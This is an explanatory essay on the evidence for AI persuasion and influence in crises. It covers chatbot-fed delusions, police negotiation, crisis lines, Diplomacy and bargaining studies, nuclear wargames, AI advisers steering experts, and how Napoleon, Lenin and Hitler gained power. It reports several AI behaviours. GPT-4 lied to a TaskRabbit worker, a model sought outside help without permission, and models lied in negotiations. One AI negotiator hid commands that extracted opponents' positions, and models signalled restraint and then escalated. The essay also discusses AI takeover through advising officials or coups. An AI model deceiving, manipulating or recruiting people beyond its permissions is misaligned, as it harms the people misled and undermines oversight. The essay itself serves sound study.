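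Some users become attached to one particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained, without any human organiser planning it, that the company restored the old model for paying users within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Those who complained were the users who cared most, and some may have missed GPT-4o more as a useful tool than as a friend.

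### Delusions after long use

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) describes the conversations. Brooks asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him that it was. He wrote to government security agencies to warn them of the dangers. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

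Brooks had no history of mental illness, so a chatbot can apparently help an otherwise healthy person become convinced of something absurd. But the idea grew out of his own questions, and ChatGPT agreed with it at each step. ChatGPT didn't choose the belief in advance and then persuade him of it. A manipulator who wants the official to sign a specific order has a harder task than one who will settle for strengthening whatever she already hopes or fears.

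Other cases involve people who were already ill or dangerous. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged over 5,000 messages with an AI companion, which encouraged him when he described his plan. However, the judge found that he had thought of killing before he became psychotic. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but no one can know whether he would have gone ahead without it.

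It is also hard to tell how often chatbots cause delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. But the World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300, or 0.33%, has schizophrenia, so many users of a service that large would show such signs even if it had never harmed anyone. Measuring the effect of chatbots would require comparing their users with similar people who don't use them.

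### People who act for AI systems

An AI system without a body can still affect the physical world if people do things for it. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 needed a human to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. AISI reported that during testing in 2026, a model tried without permission to get someone outside the test to act for it.

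Some people have helped AI systems openly. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI account on Twitter, after they exchanged messages about what it would do with the money. In 2025, AI agents in a public experiment called AI Village organised a story reading in a San Francisco park, and about two dozen people came. A human volunteer hosted it because none of the agents could be there. The novelty of helping an AI was probably much of the attraction in both cases, and that novelty may wear off.

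More troublingly, some people do unpaid work for a chatbot because they feel they owe it something. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) collects cases of users who posted manifestos written by their chatbots, campaigned for AI rights, or shared prompts meant to recreate the same personality in other people's chatbots. Lopez noticed that many of them used psychedelic drugs, had a mental illness or were already interested in mysticism. Her cases come from what people posted online, so they can't show how common this is or whether the chatbot or the user usually led.

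Paying people is simpler, but an AI system that depends on people can also be influenced by them. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office, while workers from a partner firm restocked the shelves. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts and free goods, and the shop lost money.

An AI therefore doesn't need a body to get someone to solve a puzzle, send money or turn up in a park. Most of these tasks were cheap, legal and easy to refuse, and the helpers risked little. An officer who helps an AI system with a coup risks prison or death, and none of this evidence shows that a chatbot could recruit one.

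### Why the laboratory lead is hard to find elsewhere

Lack of access and attention explains the results of the texting campaigns best. Low reply rates alone remove 90% to 99% of the effect that an experiment would predict, however skilled the persuader is. This explanation also fits the Reddit result, because people on that forum had asked strangers to argue with them. It fits less well for people who use chatbots every day, because the chatbot already has their attention.

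Everyday advice may therefore be a bigger source of influence than campaigning. For *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated 6,000 conversations on everyday questions with five models, and told the models to be persuasive in only some of them. Without that instruction, all but three of the 7,657 replies they checked used at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same questions. Their list of techniques includes encouragement and appeals to logic, which are hard to avoid when giving advice, and they didn't measure whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind.

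Slow adoption also contributes to the gap. AAPC (2026) surveyed American political consultants and found that most still used AI for internal tasks. Only 20% named writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals among its most valuable uses, down from 26% a year earlier. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that AI agents that telephone voters to persuade them were still to come. The models that beat professional canvassers had only just come out when campaigns were making their plans. If slow adoption is the main explanation, the gap should shrink over the next few elections.

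AI systems may also be less persuasive in real campaigns. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos supplied the Wisconsin chatbot, told NPR that the era of the long political text is over and that his bots open with a sentence and a question. A bot that has to be brief loses much of the advantage of making dozens of claims. The Wisconsin chatbot also had to rely on material from the group that paid for it. It is hard to tell whether such bots persuade poorly or just have poor access to voters, because nobody seems to have given AI and human canvassers the same random list of voters and compared the results.

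Safeguards probably explain less. Companies ban accounts and train their models to refuse some requests, but anyone can download an open model and train it to persuade, as the British experiments showed. Gressel and colleagues found that popular safety filters caught none of the romance-scam conversations they tested. The legitimate campaigns in the midterms were not attempting anything a model would normally refuse to help with.

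The last possibility is that AI persuasion works and people fail to notice. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. Asking people what influenced them will therefore miss much of AI's influence. Election results also miss small effects, because when polls are wrong by four points, nobody could detect that a chatbot had moved the vote by half a point.

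Poor detection can hide a small effect on millions of people, or a large effect on a few. It is much less likely to hide a large effect on millions, because somebody would have noticed the change in sales, donations or votes. The evidence so far suggests that AI systems cannot sway whole electorates at will, but there is little evidence on whether one could win over a single official who already asks it for advice.

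## Negotiations, emergencies and simulated crises

Nobody has tested an AI system against a master manipulator in a real crisis, and probably nobody would allow such a test. The closest evidence covers only parts of that situation. Police negotiators and crisis counsellors influence frightened people when lives are at stake, but nearly all of them are human. AI systems have bargained with students and fought each other in simulated wars, where opponents resist but nobody loses anything real. They have also advised professionals who were not dealing with an emergency.

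### How police negotiators talk people down

When an armed man barricades himself in a house, the police usually surround it and talk to him by telephone or from behind cover, because a negotiator who went in might be shot. Many follow the behavioural change stairway model, which the FBI's crisis negotiators developed. Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano (2005) describe its five steps in *Crisis (Hostage) Negotiation*:

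1. Active listening: the negotiator lets the man talk, repeats his last few words, names the emotion she hears ("You sound furious with your brother") and leaves silences for him to fill.
2. Empathy: she shows that she understands how things look to him, without agreeing that he is right.
3. Rapport: he starts to trust her, and she can suggest ways out that wouldn't humiliate him.
4. Influence: he becomes willing to take her suggestions, and they work out what will happen next.
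5. Behavioural change: he puts down the gun and comes out.

Negotiators learn not to rush to the fourth step. The AI systems that beat the debaters started at that step, with facts and arguments, but they were persuading strangers with mild opinions about public policy, who didn't need calming down. Their success is weak evidence of how they would do with someone who needs to be calmed down first.

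Textbooks commonly say that about 95% of police negotiations end without a death, but that figure doesn't measure how often talking made the difference. Many barricaded people are drunk, desperate or in the middle of a family quarrel, and some would presumably come out after a night's sleep without a negotiator. No police force could test this by randomly assigning armed men to a negotiator or to silence. Van Hasselt and colleagues (2006) found that FBI trainees used more active listening in role-plays after a training course, but that only shows that people can learn this first step.

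These cases suggest that a stranger's voice on the telephone can influence a life-or-death decision. But the general can hang up, while the man in the house can't leave and knows that armed police may come in if the talks fail.

Some people are also more persuasive because of what they have lived through. In 2013 Antoinette Tuff, a school bookkeeper near Atlanta, persuaded a gunman in her office to surrender, partly by telling him about her divorce and her own suicide attempt. An AI system could only invent such a story, as the AI accounts on Reddit did. A man in crisis would probably not check the story, but he might not care about it if he knew a machine was telling it.

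### Crisis lines by voice and by text

Some crisis lines offer the same service by telephone and online chat, which allows a more direct comparison of the two channels, but the results conflict. *Telephone and Online Counselling for Young People* (King et al., 2006) found better outcomes among young Australians who telephoned a helpline than among those who used its online chat. *Children's Experiences with Chat Support and Telephone Support* (Fukkink and Hermanns, 2009) studied 902 children who contacted a Dutch helpline and found that chat helped slightly more. The children chose the channel themselves, so those who used chat may have had different problems from those who called.

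King and colleagues thought the telephone did better than typed counselling because counsellor and child could cover more in the same time. An AI counsellor would remove part of typed counselling's disadvantage because it writes almost instantly, but the child would still type slowly.

People in serious distress report benefits from text conversations. *Crisis Text-Line Interventions* (Gould et al., 2022) found that nearly half of the suicidal texters who answered a survey after their conversation said they felt less suicidal. The study had no comparison group.

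*Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Raters found an AI's written replies more compassionate than those of trained hotline workers, and preferred the AI's replies even when they knew an AI had written them. The raters were onlookers, however, and people who receive sympathy value it less when they think it comes from a machine.

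McBain and colleagues (2025) gave three models a standard test for counsellors. It asks them to rate possible replies to a suicidal person, and they score better the closer their ratings are to those of experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than mental health professionals had done after special training. ChatGPT matched counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini did about as well as untrained school staff. All three models rated poor replies too highly. These models are now old, and their successors probably score higher.

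But neither experiment measured what anyone in a crisis did next, and recognising a good reply is different from getting someone to put down a gun. People who contact a crisis line also partly want help, whereas the official may want the persuader to go away.

### Cicero

AI systems have a longer record in games where the other side has its own plans. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they can break their promises.

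Cicero, a system that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, used a planner to predict each player's moves from the board and the messages, and to choose its own moves based on those predictions. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan, and filters removed the ones that made no sense. Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people who didn't know that one of their opponents was a machine. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes.

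Cicero apparently won at Diplomacy mainly by choosing better moves rather than by persuading people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) separated talk from tactics in two dozen further games between Cicero and humans. Cicero usually outplayed the humans but was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that earlier AI systems had already reached superhuman play in versions of Diplomacy without any communication.

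A system that plans better than its rivals may not need to be especially persuasive. In the game Diplomacy, it can propose deals that other players would accept on their merits and position its forces well for when alliances break. The board shows every player who holds what and who can be moved where, but in a real crisis the system would have to find that out.

### Bargaining with students and with other models

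Negotiation researchers measure success by how much each side gains compared with walking away:

surplus = value of the deal − value of the best alternative.

Suppose a seller would accept £200,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to £240,000. The total surplus is £40,000, and if they agree on £230,000, the seller gets three-quarters of it. When the parties have several issues to settle, they can also increase the total surplus. For example, an employer who badly needs someone by Monday can offer a higher salary to a candidate who doesn't mind starting early.

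*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used such exercises to compare AI with students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. The students negotiated with AI in 89 sessions over the price of a property, with the AI as buyer, and in 55 sessions over a job offer with several issues. Each session allowed up to six rounds of messages. Just before the job exercise, the students had lessons in the kind of trading it rewards. GPT-5 matched or outperformed the trained students.

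The researchers also had students negotiate with each other and models negotiate with copies of themselves. The 23 pairs of students achieved 87% of the maximum total surplus on average. Leading models varied. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%, or 90% when an added program helped them track the other side's wishes and plan ahead.

Some of the models also lied often. Zhu and colleagues reported lie rates of 32% to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lying has few consequences in a classroom exercise with a partner you won't meet again. Someone like Lyndon Johnson, who had to keep dealing with the same senators, couldn't have bargained that way for long.

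The business students were skilled opponents, but not as skilled as a negotiator like Zhou Enlai, and they were playing for course credit and a lottery prize. AI did less well in other tests. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models quickly worked out what the other side valued when they had the relevant information, but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. They often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human bargainers settled near the middle of the possible range, at $230,000, while two small OpenAI models drifted to the seller's minimum of $225,000 whether they were buying or selling.

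In the largest negotiation tournament, AI negotiators held about 120,000 negotiations, only with each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote the negotiators' instructions, and all the negotiators ran on a small model, GPT-4o mini.

The AI negotiator that claimed the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed them with a question that Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator, made famous: "How am I supposed to do that?" The hidden commands would not work on a human, though the question may well. Its opponents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition.

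Warm AI negotiators reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant ones got more from the deals they reached. This result might carry over to people. If so, a manipulator who needs the official's agreement by evening, on almost any terms, should presumably be warm. Vaccaro and colleagues had also collected 1,550 negotiations between AI negotiators and 259 people. Human and AI ratings of the experience correlated at 0.54, which is some support for applying the finding to humans, but they were still gathering data and had not yet ranked the AI negotiators against people.

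### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two could differ, so a model could promise restraint and then attack. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

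Twelve of the games had a deadline. The wins and losses against rival models changed sharply with it:

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was cautious when it had time, and its opponents learned to take advantage of this. When a deadline threatened it with defeat, it escalated suddenly, and rivals who expected restraint were unprepared. If deadlines made no difference, a swing as large as GPT-5.2's would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, as would one as large as Claude's. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not fully explain the swings.

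Claude won the games that had no deadline partly by managing its reputation. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust despite having a record of its past behaviour. A human manipulator might recognise this technique of being honest about small things and lying about the big one. No humans played, so it is unknown whether a human opponent would have noticed in time.

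Threats mostly failed. The other side reduced its level of violence after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats, demonstrations or strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing badly. There is little reason to assume that human leaders would react like these models. Payne cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. If human leaders did react like the models, an AI system that tried to frighten a general into backing down would often make him escalate.

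The games are better evidence of what kind of advice these models might give. A general who asked one for options might get a list with no concessions, and he might not notice their absence.

### Influence through advice

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (27 October 2026) describes a trial that tested whether professionals still make the important decisions when an AI does the detailed work, as they often assume. In the trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts spend about an hour with Claude working out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or close an advisory programme.

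The analysts had to make four choices along the way, each with two defensible options. One choice, described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip secretly decided which option Claude would favour. Claude had to argue honestly and could not falsify data.

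On the four choices, the analysts went with Claude's side 86% of the time. If people follow an adviser with probability *f* whichever side it takes, they choose option A with probability *f* when it favours A and 1 − *f* when it favours B. The adviser's preference therefore changes the probability by

*f* − (1 − *f*) = 2*f* − 1,

which for *f* = 0.86 is 72 percentage points. So the coin settled roughly 72 of every 100 choices, assuming that nobody picked an option just because Claude opposed it. The analysts would have made the other 28 the same way regardless.

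This is a different measure from the roughly 14-point shifts in the policy chats, and the task was easier. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), Claude gave its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions, so there was often no opinion to change. The more impressive result is that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when Claude disagreed with them.

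Claude's effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the sides assigned to Claude by coin flip predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a plausible way to steer someone. An adviser who wants the official to sign can leave the decision to her while influencing which reports she reads, which risks she considers and what she compares them with.

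Few of the analysts seemed to know this had happened. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated Claude's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned Claude. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than Claude's.

The trial had no human adviser, so it can't show that AI does this better than a respected colleague would. People have always tended to accept the first reasonable suggestion. The analysts were also new to farm programmes, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of data analysis. But many officials are also new to the subject they have to deal with in an emergency.

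An AI adviser can also mislead people without elaborate tricks. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people who faced imaginary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Some had an AI adviser secretly instructed to promote a worse option. These advisers raised preference for that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet more than three-quarters of people called them helpful. Giving the adviser a set of established manipulation tactics didn't reliably add to the effect. Some people suspected an ulterior motive without being prompted.

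Such an adviser has little use for a body. Being there in person makes a stranger harder to ignore or refuse, but an official who has asked her adviser a question already wants the answer. She will also sign the order and defend it to her colleagues herself. The adviser needs her to consult it, and it needs a good enough record that she doesn't check everything. A human adviser can have these advantages too and can also follow her down the corridor, so a body still helps, but much less than it helps a stranger.

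People may accept an AI system's advice but resist giving it formal control. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a negotiation experiment with more than 200 people. They preferred an AI adviser that left them in charge, although they got better results when the AI negotiated for them. The paper also describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that collected the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted statements for them to agree on. The participants preferred its statements to those written by a human mediator. An AI system could therefore gain influence over a divided cabinet by drafting the compromise.

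### When time is short

A crisis might increase or reduce the advantage that AI has in the laboratory. Time pressure favours a fast writer, but it also limits how much anyone can read. The AI systems tested by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged about 1,900 words per conversation, with one checkable claim for every 52 words. An official with two minutes to read, at 240 words a minute, could take in 480 words, or about nine claims instead of 37. The AI that was limited to human length packed its claims more densely, and at that density 480 words would hold about 16. That is close to the 12 claims it made when it only tied with the coached debaters.

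This estimate assumes that claims drive persuasion, which is plausible but unproven. In a typed exchange the AI would still have an edge, because a human debater needs most of those two minutes to write a single message. On the telephone, each could say only about 300 words in that time. No experiment has varied the deadline in a contest between AI and human persuaders.

There is better evidence that hurried people give more weight to what they hear first. In *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Lay-Inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) found that people under time pressure relied more on early information and on the first number they considered. This favours whichever adviser answers first, and an AI system can answer at night while the official's old friend is asleep.

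Haste may also help bad arguments persuade. In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976), Petty, Wells and Brock found that distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so, because people had less chance to think of objections or appreciate good points. An AI system might therefore be less persuasive in a noisy situation room than in a quiet chat if its case is good, and more persuasive if its case is bad.

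Some crises last for days. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisory committee, whose members he chose himself, had 43 hours of recorded discussion, which Payne puts at 260,000 words. With that much time, people can check facts and bring in colleagues they trust, and being included in the discussion matters more than speaking quickly.

### When people are frightened

Across eight experiments reported in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) found that anxiety lowered people's confidence in their own judgement, made them more likely to seek and follow advice, and left them less able to tell good advice from bad. Anxious people also paid less attention to whether the adviser had a conflict of interest. None of the experiments involved modern AI, but an AI with a hidden aim would seem to benefit from these effects as much as a human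 with one.

Fear may also make people want someone they know. In *Lending a Hand* (2006), Coan, Schaefer and Davidson told 16 married women that they might receive an electric shock. The women's brains responded less strongly to the threat when they held their husband's hand than when they held a stranger's. In *Instant Messages vs. Speech* (2012), Seltzer and colleagues put girls through a stressful test and then let them contact their mothers. Talking in person or by telephone lowered the girls' stress hormones, but typed messages did not. Both results suggest that a frightened official would get more comfort from an old friend's voice than from a chatbot's text, though they don't show that she would take the friend's advice.

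The closest thing to an experiment on obeying a machine in an emergency is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), in which Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot lead people to a meeting room. For some of them, it went into the wrong room first and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 people, including those who had just seen the robot get lost, followed it towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving by the door they had come in through. A sign on the robot identified it as an emergency guide. The study had no human guide for comparison, and people may have assumed that a university wouldn't let them come to harm. Still, the robot needed no conversational skill, because it had a clear role and people were in a hurry.

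Checking can also become stricter in an emergency. Governments can require a second signature, and banks can insist on calling back. Nobody seems to have measured whether officials check more or less than usual during real crises, so a crisis could either help an AI impostor or stop it. Knowing how a machine works seems to help people decide whether to trust it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to respond. He knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. An officer whose AI adviser had been right every day for two years would have had less reason to doubt it.

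## How individuals have gained power in real crises

Napoleon Bonaparte, Vladimir Lenin and Adolf Hitler each started without office or wealth and came to rule a great power during a crisis. Some people who worry about AI argue that if humans could do this, a system only slightly better at influencing people could do at least as much. It could advise several ambitious people at once without holding office itself, then drop those who got nowhere and concentrate on the rest. It could also wait years for an opening, as Lenin did in exile, and AI might help cause a crisis by putting many people out of work.

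This argument doesn't depend on hypnotic persuasion, or on how far an AI could surpass the best human persuaders. Critics say it ignores rivals. A security flaw in a program stays open until someone repairs it, but people who see a competitor gaining ground will copy him, resist him or join forces against him. Critics also see the famous leaders as products of their situation. In their view, a frightened country wanted a strongman and would have found another if the one it chose had died.

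Supporters reply that luck can't explain everything, because these men wanted power much more than most people do. Lenin and Hitler published their plans years before taking power. If ambition and skill made no difference, it would be a strange coincidence that many dictators had a drive that few people have.

That reply shows that ambition helps, but not that it usually works. Suppose 1,000 people in Europe between the wars wanted to be dictators and ten succeeded. All ten had the ambition, but only 1% of the people who had it became dictators.

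### What Bonaparte, Lenin and Hitler had besides persuasion

| | Bonaparte, 1799 | Lenin, 1917 | Hitler, 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A plot that politicians had already prepared | A party with majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets (workers' and soldiers' councils) | The largest party in parliament |
| Money | Loans from financiers | Party funds and some German money, in disputed amounts | Mostly members' dues and donations |
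| Force | Troops around Paris | Soldiers, sailors and armed workers | Several hundred thousand stormtroopers |
| Timing | A discredited government | A disastrous war and food shortages | Mass unemployment and a deadlocked parliament |
| Standing | Famous victories | Founder of the party | Undisputed party leader |
| What he had to do in person | Appear with the troops | Probably attend the meeting that voted for an uprising | Bargain with the president's associates |

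Bonaparte was unpersuasive on the day he took power, as Malcolm Crook recounts in *Napoleon Comes to Power* (1998). He rambled when he addressed parliament. Deputies in the lower chamber jostled him and shouted that he was an outlaw, and soldiers had to pull him out. Emmanuel Sieyès, one of the five directors who governed France, had planned the coup and needed a general for it. An earlier candidate, Barthélemy Joubert, had died in battle that August.

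Napoleon Bonaparte's brother Lucien, who presided over the chamber, then went outside and told the troops that deputies with daggers were terrorising the others. The troops cleared the hall. Lucien succeeded because he held an office the soldiers respected and they hadn't seen what happened inside. Bonaparte's own speech had nearly wrecked the coup, though the army was willing to follow him in large part because of his victories.

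Lenin tried to persuade the Bolshevik Central Committee to launch an uprising, first by letter and then in person. In September 1917 he wrote from Finland, where he was hiding to avoid arrest, and demanded that the uprising begin immediately. The committee ignored the demand and tried to keep the letters from spreading, as Alexander Rabinowitch describes in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976). On 10 October, by the Russian calendar of the time, Lenin came in disguise to a committee meeting in Petrograd. After hours of argument, the committee voted 10–2 to prepare an uprising.

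Meeting in person probably helped, but much else had changed in the four weeks between. The Bolsheviks had taken control of the Petrograd soviet, Lenin had threatened to resign from the committee, and people feared that the government would abandon the city to the Germans. The committee members had also known him for years. Leon Trotsky and others organised the seizure of power. Lenin had persuaded his party's leaders at the right moment, but in national elections a few weeks later the Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote, and in January armed men closed the elected assembly.

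Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, found that Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect on his party's vote, even though he should be the easiest case for showing that a great speaker can win over the public. They counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, before a total of at least 4.5 million people. They compared places he visited with similar places he didn't, leaving out neighbouring areas because people might have travelled to hear him.

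The exception was the presidential runoff of 1932, in which he gained one or two percentage points where he held rallies, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*. The campaign lasted only a month, and his opponent, President Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. Hitler still lost. Comparing places with and without rallies can't detect an effect that reached the whole country equally, for example through newspapers, so his speeches may have mattered more than these results suggest.

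Other propaganda did work, including Nazi marches that required thousands of people in the streets but didn't depend on Hitler. *Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) studied these marches in 622 voting precincts in Hamburg. Support for the party rose by nearly two percentage points more along the routes than in the least exposed areas, although some districts turned against it. Up to half of the total effect spread through personal contacts, which the researchers traced using the pattern of deaths in the 1918 influenza epidemic.

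Control of broadcasting also mattered. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that pro-government radio had slowed the growth of Nazi support in areas that could receive it. This effect reversed within five weeks of Hitler's appointment as chancellor, once his party controlled the radio. His skill as a speaker can hardly have changed in that time. Even under Nazi control, radio propaganda reduced support for anti-Semitic policies in places where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

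Hitler became chancellor by winning over a handful of people. In August 1932 he asked President Hindenburg for the post in person, and Hindenburg refused. The following January Franz von Papen, a former chancellor whom Hindenburg trusted, made a deal with Hitler and helped persuade Hindenburg to appoint him. Henry Ashby Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) stresses how much depended on the choices of these few men. The Nazi vote had fallen two months earlier, and Caprettini and colleagues note that many observers thought the party would never take power. This counts against the idea that Germany's situation made Hitler's rise inevitable. But Papen would have had no reason to bargain with Hitler if the Nazis had not won a third of the vote.

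### Gifted persuaders who failed

Hitler and Lenin were as talented when they were failing as when they later took power. Hitler's attempted coup in Munich in 1923 ended in police gunfire and a prison sentence. Several German states later banned him from speaking, and in 1928, more than a year after Bavaria lifted its ban, his party still won less than 3% of the vote. The party made its great gains during the Depression. In January 1917 Lenin told young socialists in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell within weeks. Lenin had been waiting for an opening and used this one to take power, but he hadn't expected it so soon.

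Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian holy man, gained influence over Russia's last empress because she believed he could heal her haemophiliac son. When the son was close to death in 1912, Rasputin sent a telegram from Siberia saying that the boy would live, and she trusted him enough to be comforted by it. But he had no such hold over the rest of the court beyond the imperial couple, and some people reacted to his influence much as the sceptics would expect. A group that included a prince and a member of parliament murdered him in December 1916.

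### Why officers join the side they expect to win

A coup is a good test of whether a small advantage in persuasion could decide a crisis. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana for his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or a kind of election that the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in a coordination game, each person has an incentive to do what the others do.

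The historian Orbach reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) that most of Naunihal Singh's interviewees said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took in a coup. Singh adds in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that some officers back the side that seems to be winning, even if they prefer the other, to avoid a civil war.

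Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 3 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. If he thinks the chance of success is *p*, joining is worth

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3.

He therefore joins only if he thinks the chance is above 75%. Raising his estimate from 70% to 80% changes the value of joining from −0.2 to +0.2, so he joins. Raising it from 30% to 40% increases the value by the same amount, from −1.8 to −1.4, but it is still negative, so he stays out. If most officers start near 70%, a ten-point increase in their estimates determines whether the coup succeeds.

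The same arithmetic shows when being slightly more persuasive matters. Suppose one persuader can raise each officer's estimate by nine points and a rival by six. If forty officers' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the better persuader wins over about 3.6 officers and the rival about 2.4. If all forty start at 67%, the better persuader wins over all of them and the rival none. The text contests measured opinions about policy, so we can't tell from them how far an AI system could shift an officer's estimate of a coup's chances.

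A persuader can also change what officers think they stand to lose. In the model of Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, an officer who gains *b* from success and loses *k* from failure joins if he thinks the chance of success is above

1 / (1 + *b*/*k*).

With *b* = 1 and *k* = 3, the threshold is 75%. If a believable promise of amnesty cuts the loss from 3 to 2, the threshold drops to 67%, and the officer whose forecast was 70% joins without changing it.

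Each officer in the model has a slightly inaccurate impression of the government's strength. As these impressions become very accurate, all officers rebel if the share needed to bring the government down is at most *b*/(*b* + *k*), and all stay out otherwise. With the original payoffs, this threshold is a quarter, so a government that needs 30% of officers to rebel before it falls will survive, even though all the officers would gain from overthrowing it.

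Real coups fit this model only roughly. Baker and colleagues counted 839 cases in which a country had at least one coup attempt in a given year, and 376 of them included a success. Attempts with broad support succeeded in 71 of 82 cases. None of the 198 conspiracies succeeded, but that figure seems to include plots that governments stopped before the plotters acted. Baker and colleagues also note that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to models of this type.

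Persuasion may matter only when the outcome is in doubt. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models a government and an opposition leader who can both spend money on propaganda. Neither does so when the government is very strong or very weak, because the result is practically settled. The model assumes that citizens believe whatever they hear, so if anything it should exaggerate the power of propaganda. Democracy Paradox reports a similar pattern in real countries, where successful coups are rare in established democracies and well-organised dictatorships, and most common in the weaker regimes between them.

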